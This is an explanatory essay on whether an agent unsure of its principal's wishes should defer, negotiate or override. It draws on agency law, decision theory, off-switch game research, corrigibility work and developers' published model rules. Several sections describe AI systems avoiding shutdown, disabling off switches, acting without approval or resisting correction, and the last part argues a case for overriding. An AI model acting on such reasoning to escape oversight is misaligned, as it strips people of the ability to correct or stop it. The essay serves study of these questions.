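# When to Negotiate, Defer or Override When an Agent Is Uncertain About Its Principal's Preferences

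## The three choices and how to compare them

An agent is a person or an AI system that acts for someone else, the principal. Lawyers act for clients, brokers act for investors, and software now books travel, buys goods and writes code for whoever runs it. The agent seldom knows exactly what the principal wants, because instructions don't cover every case, circumstances change, and people often learn what they prefer only when they see the options. An uncertain agent can leave the decision to the principal, talk to the principal before either of them decides, or act on its own estimate of what the principal wants. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied when an agent should choose each option, mostly in separate literatures.

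American agency law allows for uncertainty about what the principal wants. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of common-law rules, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent has authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what she has said and done, that she wants it done. An agent can therefore guess wrong and still have had authority. It can also lose authority without hearing from her, if events give it good reason to conclude that she would no longer agree.

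The difficulty arises with AI agents even when they have no interests of their own. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent received the choices and another received the prompt. Even with these simple gambles, about half of the people conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did so better through the prompt, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference.

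### Utility, and uncertainty about someone else's

Utility is a number that measures how much a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it therefore has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for leaving it in rain and 8 for leaving it in sunshine, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving it would have expected utility 4.4 and carrying it 4, so the walker should leave it.

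An agent choosing on another person's behalf needs to know how much more she prefers one outcome to another, which people rarely say. For example, the agent may know that she would rather be dry than wet and would rather carry nothing than carry things, but still not know whether to pack an umbrella.

The comparisons below assume expected utility theory because nearly all the formal work on deferring and overriding does. A companion entry on its rivals, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that cannot be ranked on a common scale, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

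An agent that is unsure of its principal's utilities can assign probabilities to them. If it has no way to learn more, it should act as if the average of the possible utilities were the true one. The uncertainty starts to affect its choice when it can learn something about what the principal wants from her response. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this case with a model in which a machine may act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop it.

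### Deferring, negotiating and overriding

To defer is to leave the decision to the principal and abide by it. To negotiate is to exchange information, proposals, objections or offers with the principal or another party before anyone decides. To override is to act without the principal's approval where the arrangement requires it, or against her express instruction.

An agent that acts without asking may be using delegated discretion, which is the freedom its principal has given it to decide, rather than overriding the principal. Suppose a client has told her portfolio manager to use his own judgment on any trade below $50,000. If he buys $30,000 of bonds without calling her, he is using delegated discretion. Had she asked to approve every trade, the same purchase would have been an override, even if the bonds did well. The American Law Institute lists corresponding duties to act only within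 the scope of one's authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Because authority depends on reasonable belief, an agent that acts on a fair reading of an unclear instruction has not overridden anyone, but one that picks a convenient reading to avoid asking comes much closer to doing so.

A principal usually has to decide how much discretion to grant an agent before she knows what problems will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) covers this case. She needs an agent that decides better than she would on average over the problems she is likely to face, even if it does worse on some of them. But a more capable agent gets into situations she would never have reached, so she has to compare her own performance on her problems with the agent's performance on its problems. If delegating would lead to worse problems, she may reasonably keep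 the decision even when she trusts the agent's judgment.

The word "negotiate" covers two activities that need separate treatment. In the first, the parties share an aim, but each has information the other lacks. For example, a doctor knows what an operation involves, and the patient knows how much she would mind a long recovery. Both want the treatment that suits her, and neither gains by misleading the other. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this situation. Only the human knows what she values, only the AI system knows how good its proposals tend to be, and both receive the same reward. This kind of negotiation takes time and attention but has few other drawbacks.

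The other activity is bargaining, in which the parties' interests differ, as when the patient and the doctor discuss the fee. Each may gain by exaggerating or keeping quiet. Human agents are not normally free to bargain with their own principals. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may deal with its principal as an adverse party in a transaction connected with the agency only if it acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and then gets her consent. Many people do, however, hire agents to bargain with outsiders on their behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that, in coordinating with other people, encounters competing preferences and has to decide how much of its principal's personal information to reveal.

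An agent can inform its principal and steer her towards its own preference in the same conversation. If it tells her "That supplier often delivers late", it may be giving her a fact she lacked or nudging her towards the supplier it prefers, and she cannot always tell which.

### A worked example

An assistant finds a non-refundable trip that must be booked today. It estimates a 0.7 probability that its principal would enjoy the trip, making booking worth +10 to her, and a 0.3 probability that she would hate it, making booking worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0.

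If the assistant books the trip based on its own estimate, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly better than doing nothing. If it defers to a principal who never errs, she approves the trip when it is good and rejects it when it is bad, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Real principals misread proposals, so let her make the wrong call with probability e, whether the trip is good or bad. She now approves a good trip with probability 1 − e, which contributes 7(1 − e), and approves a bad one with probability e, which contributes −6e. Deferring is worth

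7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

Deferring is worth as much as acting alone when 7 − 13e = 1, which gives e = 6/13, or about 46%. A principal only a little better than a coin toss is still worth deferring to here, because the assistant's own estimate is such a weak guide that booking without asking gains only 1.

The principal may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If she rejects a good trip with probability r and approves a bad one with probability a, deferring is worth 7 − 7r − 6a. A principal who approves everything without reading has r = 0 and a = 1, so deferring to her is worth 1, the same as never asking.

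Suppose her error rate on a bare yes-or-no request is 0.3, and that it falls to 0.1 if the assistant first talks the trip through with her, mentions the eight-hour transfer and asks whether she minds the heat. The value of deferring then rises from 7 − 3.9 = 3.1 to 7 − 1.3 = 5.7, so talking first is worthwhile as long as its burden exceeds that of bare deferral by no more than 2.6. Talking first should always be compared with the best alternative, which may not be bare deferral. If talking only lowered her error rate from 0.5 to 0.4, it would raise the value of deferring from 0.5 to 1.8, a gain of 1.3. But booking without asking is worth 1, so the conversation would be worthwhile only if its burden were no more than 0.8.

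The results are sensitive to the assistant's confidence. Keeping the payoffs at +10 and −20:

| Assistant's probability that she would enjoy the trip | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a principal who never errs | Her error rate above which acting alone is worth more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 99% confidence, the assistant has reason to override a principal who is right 19 times in 20. Whether it should depends entirely on whether the 99% is accurate. If the true figure is 70%, the assistant has given up 6.35 to gain 1, and it could not have detected the error from its own calculation.

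### The value of information

The value of information is how much learning something raises the expected value of the best decision. In the example, learning for certain whether the principal would enjoy the trip raises it from 1 to 7, so that information is worth 6.

For an ideal decision maker who gets the information free, this value cannot be negative. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the result to unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to a short paper by I. J. Good in 1967. To prove it, let g(k, j) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the inquiry gives result k. Someone who decides without inquiring must choose one act for all results and gets maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). Someone who inquires can choose an act for each result and gets Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The second sum is never smaller, because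 the informed decider can still choose the same act every time, and it is larger whenever some result would change the choice. In the trip example, the uninformed decider gets the better of 7 − 6 and 0, which is 1. The informed decider books in the good case and stays home in the bad one, which gives 7 + 0 = 7.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions, each of which can fail when an agent consults a principal. The information must be free. Getting it must not change the situation. Skyrms gives the example of the comedian Costello, who has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Similarly, an agent that asks a seller to hold an offer while it checks with its principal may find that the price has changed. The decision maker must also be confident of reasoning properly from the answer and then choosing the best act. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) shows that, for one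 method of updating, the theorem still holds when answers are only probable, as a fallible principal's may be. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not hold in general for decision makers whose probabilities or preferences are imprecise.

The theorem gives an agent a reason to ask its principal, but it doesn't show that the agent should defer. It concerns an agent that hears the answer and then does whatever looks best, whereas an agent that defers has also bound itself to obey. When e = 0.5, the principal's answer carries no information. An assistant free to ignore it books the trip regardless and still gets 1, while an assistant bound by it gets 0.5. More generally, going ahead after a "no" contributes 7e − 6(1 − e) = 13e − 6, which is positive exactly when e exceeds 6/13. Above that point, deferring is no longer worthwhile, because the assistant would expect to do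 better by booking even after a "no". Any reason to obey the answer there has to come from outside the theorem.

### Bargaining, fallbacks and impasse

When the two sides want different things, a single expected utility is no longer enough, and the standard tool is the bargaining theory that John Nash began in 1950. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a bargaining problem by the payoffs the two sides could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they do not agree. Either side can bring about the disagreement point by refusing, so the only agreements worth discussing are those that leave each side at least as well off as it would be at that point.

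Suppose a contractor would do a job for anything above $400 and the client would pay up to $700, so they could agree on any price in between. The Nash bargaining solution is the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, (p − 400)(700 − p). That price is $550 if both care only about the money and neither minds risk. If another client offers the contractor work that makes this job worth taking only above $500, the solution rises to $600, though the job itself hasn't changed. If the offer raises the contractor's minimum to $750, no price suits both.

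Nash showed that his is the only rule with four properties. It never chooses an agreement when another would help one side without hurting the other. It treats sides in identical positions the same. Its choice does not depend on the units used to measure each side's utility. And that choice stays the same if other agreements turn out to be impossible. Theorists dispute this last property, and Kıbrıs presents a rival rule that grew out of the dispute. The property about units is the useful one here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if utility only records a person's own preferences, there is no clear way to say that an outcome matters more to Alice than to Bob. The Nash solution does not require that comparison.

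Attitudes to risk affect the bargain. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. With utilities 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, they settle at 1/2. If the candidate dislikes risk more, so that its utility is √t, they settle at 1/3, which is worse for the candidate.

An impasse occurs when talks end without agreement and both sides fall back to the disagreement point. Sometimes that is the right result, as with the contractor who now needs $750. It is wasteful when both sides would have accepted some price. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains that this can happen because each side keeps its true limit private and has reason to overstate its case.

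When an agent negotiates with its own principal, the disagreement point depends on what each can do without the other's consent. If the principal can stop the assistant from booking a trip, the trip stays unbooked when they fail to agree. If the assistant can book over her objection, it may do so when they fail to agree, and she has to consider each of its proposals with that possibility in mind.

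### What the choice depends on

The formula already includes two of the factors, the agent's uncertainty and the principal's reliability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that deferring is always optimal if the principal is perfectly rational and the agent is uncertain about her utility, and never optimal if the agent knows her utility exactly and she sometimes errs. Most real cases, like the trip, involve an uncertain agent and a fallible principal, so whether to defer depends on how uncertain the agent is and how fallible the principal is.

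People tend to favour deference if they think the principal is competent and expect agents to be uncertain, or to claim more certainty than they should. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis, an agent's incentive to defer comes from the same two conditions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also makes not undermining appropriate human oversight their first priority during the current phase of AI development. People who picture a well-informed agent and a principal who is confused, absent or very young will see more room for overriding.

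If the agent's aims differ from the principal's, its choice can change even when her payoffs stay the same. If the assistant earns a commission on each booking, asking first reduces its expected commission by about a third, because the principal approves only 66% of proposals when her error rate is 0.1. A commission worth 14 on the same scale as her payoffs is enough to make the assistant book without asking, even if it weighs her utility equally with its own, and she then loses 4.7 in expectation. People who think such conflicts are normal focus less on what the agent believes than on which decisions it may make at all, or on terms that would make both sides better off cooperating.

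Negotiating also takes up the principal's attention, and offers can expire in the meantime. With an error rate of 0.3, waiting for her answer is better than booking alone only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 2.1. Emphasising these drawbacks leads to selective bargaining, which means negotiating only when the expected gain outweighs the expected drawbacks. It also favours giving the assistant discretion in advance, so that it can handle routine matters without asking.

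Reversibility can outweigh the other factors. If the assistant can cancel a bad booking for a fee that costs the principal 2, the −20 becomes −2, booking unasked is worth 6.4, and even a perfect answer from her would add only 0.6. If the bad outcome is instead −200 and can't be reversed, booking unasked is worth −53. Deferring is then worth 7 − 67e, which falls below zero once her error rate, e, passes about 10%. Above that rate, the assistant should neither book the trip nor ask her for a simple yes or no, unless talking with her can first bring her error rate down.

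## The case for deferring to the principal

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can often serve her best by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem using the off-switch game. They were responding to an older worry that a machine with a fixed goal, whatever that goal is, has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They proposed a machine that pursues whatever the human wants without knowing exactly what that is.

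In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it calculates that deferring serves the human. Other researchers, and the companies that build AI systems, want a machine to accept being stopped even when it calculates that continuing would serve the human better, because the calculation may be wrong. Most objections to deference apply to only one of these two arguments.

### The off-switch game

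The machine is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can act without asking her, which gives U, switch itself off, which gives 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action, which gives U, or switches the machine off, which gives 0. Both receive the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

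Let p(U) be the chance that she lets an action of value U proceed. Waiting is then worth E[p(U)U], where E stands for the average over the machine's probabilities. A machine that doesn't wait will take the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then avoids the loss from acting at once when U is negative, and keeps the gain that switching off would forgo when U is positive. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and Δ equals the smaller of the expected loss avoided and the expected gain kept. If the machine gives some probability to both a harmful and a beneficial action, both amounts are positive and so is Δ. In the trip example, the expected loss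 avoided is the smaller amount, so Δ is 6, which is the value of information found earlier.

The theorem requires the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning sometimes switched the machine off while it waited, p would be the same for every U, and waiting would be worth pE[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. A machine that models the human's choice as independent of U therefore gains nothing by waiting for her.

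### How confidence and human error weaken the incentive

The theorem shows that Δ is positive for any machine that is unsure whether the action would help, but Δ can be very small. Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With a rational human, the incentive to wait is

Δ = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. When σ is 2, the machine thinks there is a 31% chance that the action is harmful, and Δ is about 0.40. When σ is 0.5, the chance of harm is 2.3% and Δ is about 0.004. If the second machine sought approval for 1,000 such actions, she would stop about 23 of them and add about 4 to an expected total of 1,000. A cost of 0.01 per question, which is 1% of what each action is expected to be worth, would more than cancel the benefit.

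Real people also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A β near zero describes someone who almost never errs, and a very large β describes someone who might as well toss a coin. For a normal belief with mean μ, they showed that

Δ = σ²E[p′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here p′(U) measures how sharply her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the gain from her corrections because they depend on the action's value, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random.

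*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) reduces this to a simple rule: waiting is best exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The table applies the rule to an action with an expected value of 1.

| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ with a human who never errs | Least reliable human worth waiting for, by her chance of approving an action worth 1 |
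| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 62% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 99.97% |

The rule assumes a particular shape for the machine's belief and for the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the machine's choice for any belief and any pattern of errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the bottom row with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the argument depends on the passenger's ability to judge the driving. The example is weaker evidence against deference than it looks,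 because the car acts for the parents who sent it and can ignore the toddler while remaining fully under their control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Their machine received a noisy report of a customer's preferences. Exaggerating the noise strengthened its incentive to wait, but the machine was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from exaggeration was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from, because a very unsure machine is also bad at picking which action to propose.

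Machines that keep no record of their uncertainty have the opposite problem, which is that they defer too little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) simulated a machine that had to learn a human's preferences from 30 of her imperfect choices, and compared four learning methods across 1,000 randomly generated sets of preferences. A machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Machines using the other three methods, which tracked how uncertain the estimate was, deferred in some cases, with only small differences between the methods.

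### Objections to the theorem

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey questioned the assumption that the machine's model of the human is sound. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goal from her behaviour. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in describing the possible goals removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

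For example, suppose the trip assistant's designers forgot that people may be afraid of flying, but the principal would enjoy the trip under every set of preferences they did include. The assistant then gives no probability to a bad trip, so it expects that waiting won't prevent any losses. If she sometimes makes mistakes, Δ is negative and the assistant books without asking. Her refusals don't correct it, because its model can only explain a "no" as a mistake, and each "no" makes her seem less reliable. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a related result for robots that follow orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, there will always be some probability that it chooses badly.

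A designer can respond by allowing for considerations nobody has thought of. If the assistant assigned a 5% probability to some unlisted factor making the trip worth −20, waiting for a principal who never errs would avoid an expected loss of 1. This helps, but the 5% is another guess by the same people who overlooked flying, and the assistant must also treat her refusal as evidence of the unlisted factor. Carey concluded that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might need only one small, verified component to work, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

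*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, keeps the model of the human correct but changes the game. It considers human feedback that carries a penalty and games that last more than one round, and argues that modest changes like these can undo the result. In the normal example, Benavoli and colleagues found that when messages carry any penalty, however small, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They concluded that a person who wants to keep her off switch shouldn't penalise the machine for contacting her.

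Giving feedback takes a principal's attention, which is a better argument against asking her than against remaining stoppable. The off-switch game treats asking and remaining stoppable as a single move, so a machine that acts without waiting also escapes her control. In practice, an agent can do routine work without asking and still stop when its principal tells it to, and leaving the switch alone takes none of her attention. The objection remains serious where an action takes effect before she could intervene.

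Repetition gives the machine more reason to ask at first and less reason later. Suppose the machine with σ = 0.5 will face the same action 100 times, with the same unknown U. One answer from a rational human at the start is worth about 0.42, a hundred times its value for a single action, so the machine has a much stronger reason to ask early. After that answer, it knows whether the action is good, Δ falls to zero, and it stops asking if asking has even the slightest downside. This is harmless if she can still step in when her circumstances change, but dangerous if the machine takes her early answers as a reason to remove the switch.

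Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. More generally, a machine that defers only to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it expects to learn nothing more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference.

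In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning, since a real machine may not be the ideal decision maker that the theorem about free information assumes. Second, even an ideal maximiser might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences, because a human's decision may be a poor guide to what she wants.

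Benavoli and his co-authors answer criticisms of this kind in a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They argue that a machine can use ordinary precise probabilities to learn about a person whose preferences are imprecise, and that it can allow for the person's mistakes by modeling them. In their simulations, approximate calculations of uncertainty worked nearly as well as better ones. But they accept as an open issue that a machine might not update its beliefs in the standard way, or might choose not to update them at all. Their replies give designers a way to build a machine that defers, but don't show that every capable and uncertain machine would defer.

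The theorem also assumes that the human knows as much about the action as the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that without this assumption, even machines assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown.

### Principals who cannot rank their options

People can look unreliable without making any mistakes. Suppose a principal is choosing between two trips. The first is 10 points better for her own enjoyment and 9 points worse for her children's. She considers her enjoyment and theirs incomparable, but the booking form requires a choice, so she weighs them as best she can. If she puts weight w on her own enjoyment and 1 − w on her children's, she picks the first trip when 10w exceeds 9(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 0.47. If w averages 0.5 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05,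 she picks the first trip about 70% of the time and the second about 30%.

A machine that assumes its principal has one fixed ranking will treat changes in her choices as errors. Benavoli and his co-authors prove that if the machine also has no uncertainty about her utility, it will never defer to her, even though she has done nothing irrational. They note that developers usually collect preference data for training language models by making people pick one of two answers.

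The proposed remedy is to let the human say that she can't rank the options, and to have the machine learn several utilities instead of one. In the resulting game, if the human is rational, no alternative is better than deferring according to every one of her utilities. This is weaker than the original theorem, because when the utilities conflict, deferring may not be better than the alternatives either, which leaves the machine with no best option. To restore deference in those cases, the designer has to add a practical rule that the machine does nothing until she decides.

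### Several agents and one principal

Many companies now run several agents under one supervisor, and agents that would each defer when working alone may not defer when working together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4 times what the first would be worth alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but sometimes errs, with β = 1.

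If the second agent has cancelled its campaign, the first expects 0.49 from waiting for the manager and 0.48 from launching. If the second agent has launched, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money, whereas launching forces a split budget. The second agent faces the same problem, so both launch without approval. If neither agent randomizes, this is the only pair of choices that neither would want to change alone.

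Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't arise when the values of the two actions add up. In other cases, an agent should apply the single-agent test to the value its action adds to that of the other action. Here the first campaign adds an expected 0.384, which is above the 0.16 limit for waiting, so the agent launches it.

The agents in this example barely prefer waiting even when alone, and the result depends on their disagreeing about which campaign is good and on the manager making mistakes. If she never erred, keeping more options open for her could not make the outcome worse, and waiting would again be at least as good as anything else. The agents also can't communicate in the model, and talking might let them agree to wait. Still, a company can't infer from tests of individual agents that a group of them will defer.

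### Deference as a standing commitment

All of these results leave the decision to defer with the agent. If it misjudges what the principal wants, how reliable she is or how sure it should be, it will also misjudge when to let her stop it. Nate Soares and three colleagues proposed a different goal in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

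A designer who can't yet tell whether an agent's values are sound has a reason to want a standing commitment from it never to resist correction. Suppose resisting gains g when the agent is sound and loses L when it is flawed, and the designer thinks the chance of a flaw is f. If both kinds of agent would resist equally often, never resisting is better when fL > (1 − f)g. If L is 50 times g, that means whenever f is above about 2%. The agent's confidence doesn't appear in the calculation because a flawed agent can be just as confident as a sound one. The commitment becomes less valuable as people get better at checking what an agent values, because f falls.

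Building such an agent has proved difficult. Soares and his colleagues tried adjusting its utility function so that it would not mind being shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent won't resist shutdown, but it has no reason to keep the switch working.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more, because an agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose or gain from whether it stays on.

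Benavoli and his co-authors suggest ranking obedience to shutdown instructions above every other aim. A large bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each unfinished task is worth 10, an agent with 11 tasks left does better by ignoring the instruction. With a strict ranking, no number of tasks can outweigh obedience. The ranking also has to depend on what the human has asked for, since an agent that simply valued being off would try to get itself shut down.

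They recognise that strict rankings can give absurd results. A car with an absolute rule against killing could never fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by keeping a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. The proposal therefore works best where somebody has made stopping safe. They leave how to build the ranking into a real system to future work.

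### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models for a standing commitment of this kind in their published rules, while allowing them to disagree. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude does not have to accept its principals' views about what is true or good. It may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, and it may refuse work it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. It may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, deliberately poor work, escape from its developers' control or resistance to shutdown and retraining.

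Under these rules, Claude has a stronger duty to obey a principal when she tells it to stop than when she tells it to act. It should stop when told to, though it can object while doing so, and it can refuse to do something seriously wrong. Refusing is safer than the other forms of resistance because she can still get the work done some other way, retrain the model or switch it off. When a decision is merely unwise, Anthropic wants Claude to point out the problem and then respect the principal's choice.

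Anthropic's main reason is that its training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful values without anyone, including the model, knowing. Human oversight gives people a chance to find and correct such errors. But Anthropic does not want the commitment to depend on Claude accepting this argument or doubting its own judgment. Anthropic grants that Claude might be confident, and even right, that resisting would be good. The people overseeing Claude would not have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust it anyway. This answers the problem of fully updated deference, since the commitment is meant to hold even when the model has nothing left to learn.

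The constitution also says that if someone has stolen the model, or if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, Anthropic does not want Claude to deceive, sabotage, escape or resist shutdown. Allowing exceptions would make the commitment depend on Claude's judgment of its principals, which a flawed or manipulated model could get wrong.

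OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's own rules outrank those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Models may pursue only the goals that follow from these instructions and from the Spec. OpenAI specifically rules out self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources as goals in their own right. If a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term aims, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. If it won't do all or part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing a worse job.

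OpenAI justifies its rules partly by the risk that a model may pursue the wrong objective because its training failed, it misunderstood the task, or a third party misled it. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who asks the assistant to clean up her desktop and finds that it has deleted all her files. An assistant without bad motives can do this damage if it guesses her wishes wrongly and is free to act on the guess.

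Both documents describe what the companies want, but training may not achieve it. Anthropic therefore also tries to give Claude good values, so that if Claude's commitment to oversight fails, it will still have reasons to treat people decently.

### Good actions forgone

The drawback of a standing commitment is that the agent must stop even when the principal is wrong. In the trip example, if she says no to a good trip, the agent gives it up, however strong its evidence. An error rate of 0.1 lowers the value of deferring by 1.3, with 0.7 of that coming from her refusing good trips and 0.6 from her approving bad ones.

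When the stakes are higher, deferring can harm people other than the principal. An agent might find evidence that its employer is concealing a dangerous defect, report it internally and be told to drop the matter. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle fit its idea of safety, once the agent has exhausted other options. For now it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful and society hasn't set up ways to handle such reports from AI systems. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. Agents that follow either rule will sometimes leave preventable harm in place.

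Anthropic acknowledges that an AI that never resists will also not resist when resisting would be ethical. It hopes the losses are small, admits they might not be, and accepts them because people can't yet reliably verify an AI system's motives and reasoning. The size of the losses depends on how often agents know better than the people they work for. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that a robot can outperform its human only by departing from her orders.

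## The case for overriding the principal

A principal can give an order by mistake, or without knowing a fact that would change her mind. If the agent obeys, it leaves her worse off by her own standards. People who defend overriding argue that an agent should serve her preferences, and that her orders are only evidence of them, though usually good evidence.

### No time to ask

John Stuart Mill described the classic case in *On Liberty*, his 1859 defence of individual freedom. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

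Mill kept this permission narrow. If the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk, so a bystander should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think. Later in the same chapter, he argued for usually leaving people to their own choices because a voluntary choice is evidence that a person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. The man's step onto the bridge shows that he wants to reach the other side, but not that he would accept a fall, because he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. If he hears the warning and walks on, his choice is also evidence that he accepts the risk of falling.

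The common law has a similar exception for agents, called agency of necessity, under which an agent's act in an emergency can bind a principal who never authorised it. A Thomson Reuters law textbook lists four conditions: the agent must have charge of someone else's property, there must be a commercial need to act, reaching the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the agent must act in good faith in the owner's interest. LegalGuide.ie's *Types of Agency* adds that the agent's course must be the only reasonable and prudent one available. In the textbook's example, Great Northern Railway v Swaffield (1874), nobody came to collect a horse that a railway company had carried to a station. The company put the horse in a stable, and the court made the owner pay the bill.

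According to *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, agency of necessity is unusual because it operates without the principal's knowledge or will. That may be why courts have kept it narrow. *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* describes a marked reluctance to extend it beyond the recognised categories. An agent with a phone can seldom claim that asking the principal was impossible. In one dispute, the master of a stranded ship hired salvors on behalf of the cargo owners, who refused to pay because he could have asked them first. The English Court of Appeal ruled for the cargo owners in 1990.

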